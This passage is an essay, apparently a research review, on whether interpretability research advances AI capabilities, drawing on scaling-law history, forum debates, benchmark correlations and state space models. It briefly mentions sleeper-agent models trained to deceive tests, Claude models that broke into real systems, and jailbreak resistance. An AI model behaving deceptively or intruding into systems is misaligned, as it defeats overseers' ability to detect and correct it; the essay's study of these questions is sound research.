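Potts answers the Bitter Lesson by arguing that findings about networks don't have to lead to customised designs. Potts's example is positional encoding, which is how a transformer represents the order of its tokens. Researchers identified the limitations of encoding each token's absolute position and, by studying transformers and what they learn, found schemes that worked better at scale. These schemes helped make possible today's very long context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), which scaling up the old scheme alone would not have done. This is a good example of analysis leading to a general improvement, but Potts describes it as interpretability only "in a broad sense", and the researchers were looking for something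 that worked better. It is therefore weak evidence against an argument about research with other aims.

Nuclear physics is a better counterexample. Another commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that the scientists who studied fission were not working on weapons, although many other people were. Those people would not have arrived at an atomic bomb by gradually improving ordinary explosives. Competition makes an outsider unlikely to find a small improvement first, but it is less of a barrier to discovering a new approach. This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's view that foundational insights are the riskier kind. An interpretability finding also doesn't have to beat every other idea. Developers can combine improvements, so it only has to be worth adding.

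Interpretability might also help the people it is supposed to compete with. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024) argues that even a partial view inside neural networks would let AI companies notice where their models are inefficient and evaluate new capabilities better. It also argues that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that companies can use in their products. If so, some interpretability research isn't really aimed elsewhere, and the third argument doesn't apply to it. The post offers little evidence for either claim. Its one technical example is a remark by the designers of Hyena, an alternative to attention, about using interpretability benchmarks. Still, I expect capabilities researchers to adopt good interpretability tools, because they are the people best placed to use them.

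The history of scaling laws only partly supports the competition argument. OpenAI's safety-minded researchers were not the first to study scaling laws, and they got some things wrong, but they still influenced how developers trained their models.

### The cost of making networks interpretable

The fourth argument concerns research that changes networks to make them easier to understand. Casper points out that such methods often make networks worse at their tasks, and gives these examples:

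- disentanglement, which encourages separate parts of a network to represent separate properties;
- adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs that someone has altered to fool it;
- modularity, which divides a network into parts with distinct jobs;
- bottlenecks, which force information through a small number of intermediate values;
- compression, which makes a network smaller.

Casper thinks that more interpretable models are less capable in most existing examples, with exceptions that include tools for editing models and some architectures. Superposition, in which a network packs many features into few neurons, may be one reason. It lets a network represent more than a network of the same size with one neuron per feature, so forcing a network to keep its features apart wastes some of its capacity.

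The history of machine learning fits this pattern. Woodside and Hendrycks describe a move from decision trees, which a person can read as a series of simple questions, to random forests, which combine many trees and are too complicated to follow, and then to neural networks. They quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" when the goal is prediction. If that is generally true, developers who want capable models have a reason to avoid interpretable ones, and publishing this kind of research should do little to speed them up. Casper concludes that publishing it may be especially important.

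The conflict isn't always severe. Hobbhahn and Chan cite SoLU, a change to the function that determines each neuron's output, as evidence that some gains in interpretability come with almost no loss of capabilities. SoLU was meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and the model still performed about as well as before. This counts against a strict trade-off, but it isn't an example of spillover, because the model didn't become more capable.

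A more serious weakness is that the argument doesn't apply to much of the field. Researchers who use probes or sparse autoencoders, or who trace circuits, typically study networks without changing them, so they don't sacrifice performance. Findings from less capable but more interpretable models may also apply to ordinary ones. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough on superposition that makes transformers both more efficient and easier to understand. They predict that developers would quickly make the new architectures less interpretable again as they modified them by trial and error. In that case, the efficiency gains would outlast the gains in interpretability.

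Even some of the methods on Casper's list could be useful for capabilities. Compression may make a network slightly worse, but it also makes the network cheaper to run. A developer with a fixed budget could spend the savings on more training, or on letting the model work longer on each problem. To know whether a method helps capabilities, we have to compare models at equal cost rather than compare the same network before and after the change.

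### The claim that spillover has been close to zero

If the structural view is right, there should be few cases in which interpretability has improved AI systems. Woodside and Hendrycks went further in 2022, writing that transparency research, their name for work that makes models easier to understand, "currently is not having any impact on capabilities research". Hendrycks, who posts on forums as Dan H, has also taken the track record as evidence that transparency research advances safety relative to capabilities (differential progress).

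Woodside and Hendrycks offer little evidence for this claim. They say the field's insights have not helped researchers understand how to improve models, but they don't survey past advances or measure anything. Their claim is an expert judgement that good counterexamples could refute. Ten months later, Hobbhahn and Chan made the more cautious claim that work interpreting particular networks had made a counterfactual contribution to very few gains in capabilities.

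Measurements would be more convincing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) discusses how to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Researchers could check that balance by testing a model on both before and after applying a technique. That would work well for a method like SoLU, but it would miss the effect of a finding that inspires another team to build a different architecture a year later. The induction-head result would be most likely to advance capabilities in this second way.

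Potts thinks there are already many counterexamples. The earliest in his article is from 2013, nine years before Woodside and Hendrycks made their claim. Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing an image classifier's output back to its causes, and used it to find a classifier that set a new standard on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Potts also lists state space models that drew on induction heads, better ways to steer language models from the inside, and register tokens, which improved image-processing transformers. He doesn't estimate how much each advance depended on interpretability or how soon someone would have found it anyway, and he still advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models. Even so, Zeiler and Fergus's result is hard to reconcile with a record of no capabilities gains, because their method is clearly transparency research.

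Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledge that some work could have capabilities externalities if transparency included everything that helps people understand models better, such as the study of scaling laws, but they don't define it that broadly. Spillover is low under their definition partly because the most useful kind of understanding belongs to another field. Potts counts even informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, and so credits the field with a part in all major innovations. That definition includes the work of almost every careful engineer, which is partly why it makes spillover high. Neither definition helps someone decide whether to publish a particular circuit.

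If interpretability research had rarely advanced capabilities, that would also be weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Woodside and Hendrycks gave transparency their lowest rating for tractability because the field had struggled to find a solid approach and had not met its own goals, such as finding special functions that another person had hidden in a model. Methods that fail at their intended purpose will rarely improve capabilities by accident, whatever kind of knowledge they are meant to produce.

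## The view that interpretability is only less mature

People who hold the maturity view mostly agree that interpretability has done little for capabilities, but they blame the quality of the methods.

### One body of knowledge with two uses

Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They argue that better tools give better insights into networks, which help both people who want safer models and people who want stronger ones. The lack of capability gains so far may only mean that interpretability is too far behind the state of the art to be useful, and this could change once it catches up.

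Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher whose opinion appears with the post, thinks interpretability is very far behind. In his view, proper alignment probably requires people to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs roughly as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He expects that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. He says engineers found current architectures largely by guesswork, and he sees little sign that these are close to the best possible with the available hardware and data.

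Measurements by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 give some idea of how much room for improvement there might be. In the applications they tested, error fell with the amount of training data n roughly as 1/n^p, with p usually between 0.07 and 0.35. In theory, p could be 0.5 or even 1 at best. Halving the error takes about 20,000 times as much data when p is 0.07, but only four times as much when p is 0.5. Nothing they tried changed p, though, and they suspected that it depends on the problem or the data, in which case understanding the network might not help raise it. Better architectures only lowered the whole curve, but even that is valuable when the curve is so flat. At p = 0.07, an architecture that cuts the error by 10% reduces it as much as using 4.5 times as much data would.

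In a comment on the post, Bushnaq argued that "it's all one tech tree", a term from strategy games in which each discovery unlocks later ones. He doubts that many deep insights help people align networks without also helping to improve them. Some may help one goal a little more than the other, but he doesn't think researchers could tell which in advance. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. He also expects that aiming a powerful AI at a chosen goal is harder than building one, so anyone who works out how to aim one will probably have learned most of how to build one along the way.

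Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, expects a similar order of events. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that interpretability research isn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if it succeeds enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects it to find serious capability improvements first. He still supports interpretability research, and considers it more urgent to keep direct capabilities research private.

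Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, holds a milder version of this view. He thinks interpretability has had little impact on either capabilities or alignment, "mostly because we aren't very good at it", and that real understanding would help both, with the two benefits fairly correlated. For example, using interpretability to assist reinforcement learning from human feedback could easily make models both more capable and better aligned. But he also thinks success would be far better on balance than most capabilities work, and asks whether some research directions favour capabilities much more than others.

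All four positions are forecasts made in spring 2023 by people who know the field well. None is based on a measurement of how understanding affects capabilities.

### Learning curves before 2020

The history of scaling laws seems to support the maturity view. Researchers spent decades fitting learning curves, which show how a model's error falls as it trains on more data, before anyone used them to plan a model like GPT-3.

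At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to avoid training poor image classifiers on a full dataset. The obvious shortcut is to train every candidate on a small sample and keep the best one, but the candidate that does best with 10,000 examples may be worse than another with 60,000. They modelled the two errors of a classifier as

test error = m + k/n^p

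training error = m − k/n^p

where n is the number of training examples and m is the error that both approach as n grows. Adding the two gives 2m. Subtracting them gives 2k/n^p, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A few cheap runs on small samples are therefore enough to estimate m, k and p and to extend the curve.

Cortes and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits, and a modified version of it. After 12,000 examples, the modified network was clearly going to do better, but they wanted to know how much better before spending three weeks training it on all 60,000. From three measurements, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the original. They then ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

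Theorists working on the same curves, including the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, derived power laws from assumptions about the learning problem. Müller, Finke and colleagues tested these laws in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* by training small networks on a supercomputer, and found the predicted 1/n decline when there were many training examples. But these exponents were much too optimistic for practical applications. A developer who assumed an exponent of 0.5 when the true one was 0.07 would have badly underestimated how much data to collect.

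Hestness and colleagues therefore measured the exponents, which took about 50 years of GPU time. They proposed uses for the results, including testing new architectures on small datasets and estimating how much computing power a target would take. They also used the curves to find faults. When their language models began to do worse than the trend predicted, they searched more thoroughly for good training settings, and larger batch sizes and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended the work by calculating how much data was needed to reach a target error, and found that language tasks needed the most.

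Developers still could not learn from these studies how to divide a fixed compute budget. Hestness and colleagues had looked for the model size that suited each amount of data, which is a different problem. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted equations in which model size, data and training time varied together, and derived the best allocation from them. They wrote that their results "go beyond mere observation to provide a predictive framework", and described a "simple prescription" for efficient training.

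The shift from describing training results to prescribing how to train was less abrupt than it looks. In 1993, Cortes and colleagues were already using a curve to decide whether a training run was worthwhile. By 2020, the equations covered the quantities developers had to trade off, the data came from the kind of model they wanted to build, and training runs were so large that a better plan could save a great deal of compute.

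Understanding of the curves did not change much. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules, and hoped that someone would find an underlying theory. In 2021, after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* still described theoretical understanding of these laws as "largely lacking" outside simple cases. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review from the same year, considered power laws no more than a good candidate, partly because few studies had tested them against alternatives.

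This history supports one part of the maturity view, that a line of research can have a modest effect for decades and then a large one within a few years. It doesn't support the idea that deeper understanding causes the change. From the beginning, learning curves described things engineers could control, and they became more useful as researchers measured more of those things over a wider range. If interpretability followed the same path, the turning point would come when researchers measured how training choices affect circuits, which could happen long before anyone could write GPT-2 by hand.

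### The rising cost of trial and error

Rising costs are another reason to expect more spillover in future. A commenter on Soares's post, who had been sceptical that interpretability would advance capabilities, said a conversation had raised this point. Most advances other than scale seemed to come from people adjusting architectures and seeing what worked. This gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers may look elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability is an obvious place to look.

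A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose that each experiment costs c and that a fraction p of the ideas engineers try improve the model. They then spend c/p on experiments, on average, for each improvement. If interpretability helps them choose better ideas and raises the success rate to q, they save

c × (1/p − 1/q)

per improvement. If the success rate rose from 2% to 5%, for example, they would need 20 experiments instead of 50. The saving grows in proportion to c, so an interpretability method that isn't worth its cost when experiments are cheap could become worthwhile when they are expensive. Developers already seem to spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

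However, interpretability also takes more resources as models grow. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but trace features across several layers, can take thousands of processor-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for the largest models. If the resources needed to understand a model grow as fast as those needed to experiment on it, an increase in model size alone gives engineers no new reason to prefer understanding to experimenting.

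Engineers can also reduce the amount of computing the experiments need. In 1993, Cortes and colleagues had more candidate networks than they could feasibly train, so they extrapolated from small runs, without needing to know how any of the networks worked. Researchers have since used scaling laws for the same purpose, so the computing demands of training have led them to improve their forecasts at least as much as their explanations. Small experiments are less helpful when a behaviour appears only in large models, and interpretability might have more to offer there.

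Automation may further reduce the effort that trial and error takes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models without human help. It worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as privacy violations, and for each one found a fix that improved benchmark scores without making the model less capable. An AI that can do this can presumably test ideas for improving capabilities too. Automation saves researchers' time but not the compute for each training run, and developers could also use it for interpretability research. So it weakens the economic argument mainly where researchers' time is the bottleneck.

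The rising cost of experiments gives developers a reason to want better guidance. Interpretability can provide it only if researchers can use it to predict the result of a design change more cheaply than they could with a small training run.

### Telling immaturity from structural limits

If interpretability has produced few capability gains, that is almost equally likely on either view. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a record is 90% if the field is merely immature and 98% if its findings are structurally unsuited to design. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should then give the structural view a probability of 52%. The views differ much more in what they predict as the methods improve:

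| | If interpretability is only immature | If the limits are structural |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Uses in safety and in model design grow together | Uses in safety grow while uses in design stay rare |
| The best-understood mechanisms | They lead to more improvements than poorly understood ones | They lead to few improvements, however good the explanation |
| Engineers' habits | Engineers increasingly consult interpretability before choosing a design | Engineers choose designs with training runs and use interpretability to check the result |

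Researchers understand small networks best, but these networks offer only a weak early test. Nanda has reverse-engineered a small network that learned modular arithmetic (the kind of addition used on a clock face), and says he would be "pretty surprised" if this work were directly useful for capabilities. That fits the structural view, but programmers already know how to do modular arithmetic, so nobody stands to gain from a better network for it.

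Even these small networks are harder to understand than they seem. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Explanations of toy networks still need this much correction, so researchers have yet to try designing a large model from a complete account of how one works. The maturity view has therefore not had a fair test at the level of understanding Bushnaq has in mind.

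Safety uses of interpretability have grown recently. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work, including investigations of why Claude models broke into real systems. If methods good enough for such investigations remain useless for design over the next few years, the structural view will look stronger. But the comparison has to account for where researchers put their effort, since people tend to find uses where they look for them. Anthropic's team chose to work on safety, as did Google DeepMind's when it gave up ambitious reverse engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The fairest test would be for a team to try just as hard to improve models with the same tools and publish its failures as well as its successes.

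### Whether the two benefits have to grow together

Hobbhahn and Chan's argument doesn't support the claim that interpretability's benefits for safety and capabilities are proportional. Let u be how well researchers understand a network, from 0 to 1, and let S(u) and C(u) be the resulting benefits for safety and capabilities. Their premises imply that S and C both rise with u. The benefits are proportional only if C(u) is the same multiple of S(u) at every level of understanding, which isn't generally true of two rising functions. For instance, if S(u) = u and C(u) = u^3, researchers halfway to full understanding would have half of the safety benefit but only an eighth of the capability benefit.

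Soares expects something closer to the opposite, with large capability gains arriving while the main safety benefit is still some way off. His prediction therefore differs somewhat from Hobbhahn and Chan's, although all three expect successful interpretability to advance capabilities. His order of events makes sense if safety requires nearly complete understanding. An engineer can improve a model by understanding one inefficient component, but ruling out deception requires knowing all the places where it could occur.

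Whether the benefits grow together therefore depends largely on what safety requires. Bushnaq thinks researchers need to understand a model well enough to build one, and anyone who can do that has learned something about design. If safety mainly requires people to notice when a model is misbehaving, much less understanding might be enough. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively in ways standard tests miss. Others later showed that they could detect this behaviour from the models' activations. Such a detector can be useful for safety without helping anyone design the next model.

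Hobbhahn and Chan describe probes and other detection methods as less risky to publish, which suggests that some methods may have a better ratio of safety to capability benefits than others. If they do, proportionality can hold at most for the field as a whole, and researchers could improve the overall ratio by choosing what to work on. Bushnaq thinks they can't do this reliably for deep insights.

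Detection can still help capabilities, depending on what it detects. A developer who could see that a model was guessing, for example, could have it check its answer. But detecting deception doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, because a deceptive model may be just as good at its tasks. Even then, a developer might release a stronger model sooner because the detector made it seem safe enough.

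Bushnaq's comparison with nuclear technology is also not decisive. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, but most power reactors run on uranium that is far too dilute for a bomb, and governments try to control the steps needed to get from one to the other. People can therefore treat two applications differently even when they share a theory. The shared theory itself is hard to control, though, and a foundational insight into how networks compute would be more like nuclear physics in this respect than like uranium fuel.

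Despite these objections, better understanding of networks probably still raises the chance of useful capability ideas. For foundational insights, the two benefits may well be closely linked, but for detection I see no good reason to expect them to be proportional.

### Why past spillover would be little reassurance

If the maturity view is right, interpretability's safe record so far is mainly evidence about weak methods. Someone who looked at research on learning curves in 2016 would have found respectable work with a few practical uses, and could easily have concluded that publishing more of it was harmless. Within four years, labs were using it to guide the largest training runs in the field. If interpretability methods improved enough to be valuable for safety, their past record would no longer be a good guide to their effect on capabilities.

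This applies to current lists of risks as well. Barez and colleagues sort the risks of interpretability into false confidence, tools that fail in use, attackers who exploit the findings, and resources diverted from other safety work. They don't include faster capabilities progress. They also argue that possible misuse doesn't justify restricting the research, but they mean attacks on safeguards, where openness helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. Openness can't similarly undo an insight that makes every developer's models stronger.

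Successful interpretability would not necessarily do more harm than good. If its benefits to safety and capabilities both grow tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and people who thought the tradeoff worthwhile before could still think so. The commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares, preferred a world in which interpretability tools had advanced capabilities by six months but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. 1a3orn thought such tools get better because thousands of people use and correct them, so keeping them secret would make them worse. Such wide use would also link the two benefits in practice, because many of those users would be trying to build better products.

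Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers first share work that could greatly advance capabilities only with a small, trusted group, and publish their other work widely. Nanda worries more about paralysing the field than about indirect effects on capabilities, and would rather steer researchers away from projects that are mainly useful for making models stronger. Bushnaq wants researchers to agree on confidentiality and secure ways to collaborate before they need them. He expects that people will often discover an insight's uses only years after it is published, when it is too late to keep it private.

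## The view that one case cannot predict the other

People who hold either of the first two views treat scaling laws as a precedent and disagree about whether interpretability will follow it. People who hold the third view think the precedent can't settle that question. They argue that it is a single case, that people remember it because it advanced AI capabilities, and that "scaling laws" and "interpretability" are poorly matched categories.

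### A case chosen for its outcome

People cite scaling laws in debates about interpretability because scaling laws advanced capabilities. If they had been useless for training, few people would mention them now. This makes them a poor guide to how often research motivated by safety advances capabilities.

Suppose there are 40 lines of safety-minded research, and major spillover is either rare (a 5% chance for each line) or common (a 50% chance for each line). At first, both possibilities seem equally likely.

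- Someone picks one line at random and finds that it spilled over. This is ten times as likely if spillover is common, so the probability that it is common rises from 50% to 91%.
- Someone searches all 40 lines for one that spilled over, and finds it. If spillover is common, the search is almost certain to succeed. But it also succeeds 87% of the time if spillover is rare, because 1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87. The probability that spillover is common rises only to 53%.

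The scaling-law case entered the debate through something much more like a search for examples than a random draw. Even a randomly chosen case would leave the rate of spillover very uncertain. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, finding spillover in one random case would leave a 95% range from 16% to 99%.

A second famous case doesn't help much if people remember it for the same reason as the first. plex argues that methods for making AI obedient have sped up the industry, because ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so fast without being helpful. That may well be true, but a fair sample would also include work that nobody brings up. For example, a commenter on the forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* says that most research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't apply to existing models at all.

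Selection bias matters less for learning how spillover happens than for estimating how often it happens. Engineers could act on scaling laws for the same reasons however the case came to our attention. So the case can still help us work out what would let engineers act on an interpretability finding, but not how often to expect such findings.

### Categories that are too broad

plex's own analogy is also a single case. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. plex was surprised by this until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The suggestion is that companies may support interpretability for a similar reason.

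Commenters replied by considering parts of the space programme separately. One said that less than half of the budget for the Apollo moon landings went on launch vehicles and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are not much use for delivering nuclear weapons. The same commenter said that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets, so much of the technology passed from the military to NASA. Another added that some satellites proved valuable to the military while spacesuits and life support did not, and that nobody could have been sure of this at the time. An overall figure for spillover from the space programme would have done little to help someone decide whether to work on spacesuits.

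Interpretability research is just as mixed. Casper doubts that mechanistic interpretability is the right category to ask about. Casper, Bushnaq and Nanda differ a good deal on how the field might affect capabilities, and all three co-wrote the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, which covers both monitoring models and improving how they train. Those two activities probably don't have the same effect on capabilities.

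*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* similarly objects to the terms "capabilities" and "alignment". Interpretability is only one part of alignment, and the post breaks it down further into transformer circuits, superposition, Shapley values (a way of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs) and methods for extracting a model's knowledge. Each may have a different effect on capabilities.

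The post divides capabilities research into work that improves models within the current paradigm and work that opens up a new one. Examples of the first kind are finding better hyperparameters and slightly changing an existing architecture. The post's examples of the second are a new and better architecture and a general finding about existing ones, such as scaling laws.

The author, who disclaims any expertise, suspects that most interpretability research isn't well suited to improvements within a paradigm, because engineers already test ideas too quickly for current tools to help. The post also includes a counterexample from another forum user, habryka, who says that tools for visualising training often speed up this testing. The author is less certain about new paradigms.

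Scaling laws belong on both sides of this division. Choosing the size of a transformer and the amount of text to train it on is a clear case of tuning an existing design, but persuading companies to pay for far larger models changed the direction of the field. If scaling laws had both kinds of effect, interpretability could resemble them in one and not in the other. A commenter on the post worries mostly about the second kind, in which people see promising results, invest more money and then compete harder for further capabilities.

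The comparison is also between one successful line of work and a whole field. Most learning-curve research before 2020 had modest uses, as has most interpretability research so far. Comparing the best result from one field with a typical result from another would make interpretability look safer even if the two fields were equally likely to produce something important.

Anthropic decides whether to publish research case by case rather than by research area. Chris Olah, a co-founder known for interpretability research, wrote that the company doesn't regard any area as "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases.

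### Influence on how engineers think

Even with well-chosen categories, someone would have to decide whether to count influence that can't be traced to a particular model. Commenters on plex's post disagreed about this. One, who doubted spillover, thought nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. Another would have bet against this, because Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning and had probably improved many of their decisions about capabilities.

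Olah's defender compared this work to the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. Although it is hard to name anything concrete the book has done for machine learning research, it is a favourite of many of the field's best contributors, and good explanations of the basics make a big difference to people's work.

The sceptic replied that direct usefulness is quite different from a diffuse public good, which companies have less reason to pay for. The sceptic also doubted that intuitions from interpretability had helped capabilities much, and asked for an example. The most important intuitions, the sceptic said, seemed to come from elsewhere. Someone else asked how the sceptic could be sure of hearing about a training improvement that depended on interpretability.

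The distinction between direct and diffuse benefits matters for why companies fund this research, the thread's original topic. It matters less for capability spillover, because an improvement still counts even if nobody can trace it to the research. Estimating what would have happened without the research is the harder problem. Without *Linear Algebra Done Right*, students would have learned linear algebra from another book, so its contribution is only the difference between the two books.

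A commenter had made much the same point about Olah's blog in the 2023 discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The commenter thought that the work on image models had not improved those models, that the work on recurrent networks had lost its relevance once transformers replaced them, and that a Stanford course explained backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust each parameter) about as well as the blog did. The reply was that the basic ideas carry over. People often borrow terms from the study of image models to describe how language models build complex features out of simple ones.

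Two people in that discussion tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. One expected that if top machine-learning people listed the best reading for becoming a better engineer, several of Olah's publications would be in the top 10 and the top 100. The other thought the top 10 would be practical material on topics like debugging and software libraries, and put the odds at about 4 to 1 against any of Olah's interpretability pieces appearing there. The first person would then bet on the top 10 only at 2 to 1 in their own favour, because a place in it would be so hard to get.

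These odds are closer than the argument suggests. Someone who would bet on an event at 2 to 1 but not at even odds gives it a probability between 33% and 50%. The other person's odds imply 20%. So both thought Olah's work would probably miss the top 10. A survey would also measure only what engineers recommend, and they can recommend an article that never changed how they build models.

They also disagreed about the size of the effects. One doubted that even a well-known writer on AI accounted for 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. The other replied that almost no individual does, but that field-wide publishing norms might change the speed of progress by around 10%. Neither figure was measured, but both claims could be true, since many tiny influences can add up to a large one.

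### People who change fields

Interpretability could also advance capabilities by training people. A commenter on plex's post argued that it prepares people for ordinary machine-learning engineering jobs better than any other alignment research does. In the commenter's view, many young researchers choose it partly because it keeps well-paid jobs open to them. Companies, in turn, like it partly because they know how to judge the work and may later move the people they hire to capabilities work. When plex later reviewed the post, plex listed this among the arguments the post had left out.

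Another commenter doubted that companies think this way, at least at Google DeepMind, but found it plausible that individuals do. A third asked whether the causation runs the other way, with people who already like engineering choosing interpretability because it suits them. If so, many of those who end up in capabilities work might have done so anyway.

Some people also move in the opposite direction, from capabilities work to interpretability. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, a commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued for recruiting academics aggressively. The commenter said colleagues there were already publishing many papers that safety researchers might call capabilities work, and would publish something anyway. If they switched to interpretability, they would probably choose topics useful in both areas, but the commenter still saw that as progress.

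The effect on careers depends on what the same people would have done without interpretability training. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people with this training later work on capabilities. The training has added ten people to capabilities research if only 20 would have done so without it, but has kept ten away if 40 would have. A list of former interpretability researchers at AI companies would look the same in both cases. The training might also make the 30 better at capabilities work, which a headcount would not measure.

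### What benchmark correlations can measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tries to replace arguments about what counts as safety with measurements. It examines whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. If they don't, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

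Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many language models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. A model's value on this sum is its capabilities score. For the 26 chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in scores.
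3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer. Then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If no models are tied, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, S is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. A value of −100% means that the two orders are exactly opposite.

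Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as a low correlation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
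| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Absence of discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability, but some individual figures are unreliable. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark based on text adventure games, the correlation for avoiding power-seeking is −46% in the preprint but 0.46 in the version that Ren and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference. More capable models therefore look more power-seeking in the preprint and less power-seeking in the published version.

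Ren and colleagues also concluded that intuitive arguments are poor predictors of these correlations. This is a fair warning about both the structural view and the maturity view, which rest largely on such arguments. But they wrote the arguments on each side themselves and didn't count how often each kind was right, so they showed that intuition can fail but not how often it does.

The method doesn't yet work for interpretability. It requires an established benchmark on which to score many models, and Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had none. Even if researchers had a good measure of how easy a model is to interpret, and found that more capable models scored higher, they still wouldn't know whether interpretability research had made any of those models more capable.

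The same measure can also capture different things in different comparisons. The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues say it may isolate that property when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but when they compared different language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. To measure spillover from a research field, we would need to compare what happened with the research to what would have happened without it, and a ranking of finished models doesn't do that.

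### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would start with a defined set of findings from each field, chosen before anyone looked at what became of them. The set might include every finding about interpretability or scaling that appeared at certain conferences and on certain company blogs over three years. Researchers would have to choose findings by content rather than label because, as Ren and colleagues point out, people often treat work as safety research simply because a safety team released it. They describe some of this work as "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper.

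The set would have to be large, because major gains may be rare. Even 300 independent findings with no major gain among them would show only that the true rate is probably below 1%. The set would also leave out any results that companies had kept private, which may be the most useful for capabilities.

Next, researchers would trace what developers did with each finding and measure any gain at equal cost. Citations are weak evidence that developers used a finding, because a paper can cite one that didn't influence the design. Interviews with the engineers would be better, though some may misremember where an idea came from and some couldn't discuss it.

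The last requirement is an estimate of what would have happened without the finding. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* describes a hypothetical case in which an interpretability team publishes a result that could improve models, and the rest of the field drops its usual methods and rushes to exploit it. Even then, the field might progress less than it otherwise would have. Suppose the usual methods would have cut the compute needed for a given performance by 30% over the next year. If the new ideas cut it by 35%, interpretability has contributed five percentage points, not 35. If they cut it by only 25%, interpretability has slowed progress, even though every new model that year would use ideas from it.

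Estimates like these always involve judgement, and when the influence is diffuse, they may be little better than guesses. They are easier to make when a single finding led to a specific design, because the designers can say where they got the idea and other researchers can test whether the design works without it.

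## Have findings about circuits changed model architectures?

The clearest accounts of using a circuit finding come from researchers who were designing alternatives to attention. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by carrying forward a memory of fixed size, called its state, and updating it at each token:

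x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t

y_t = C x_t + D u_t

Here u_t is the input at token t, x_t is the state, y_t is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. In 2022, these models did well on audio and other long signals, but they predicted text noticeably worse than transformers.

### The recall tasks behind H3

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know what state space models were missing. They took two small tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning:

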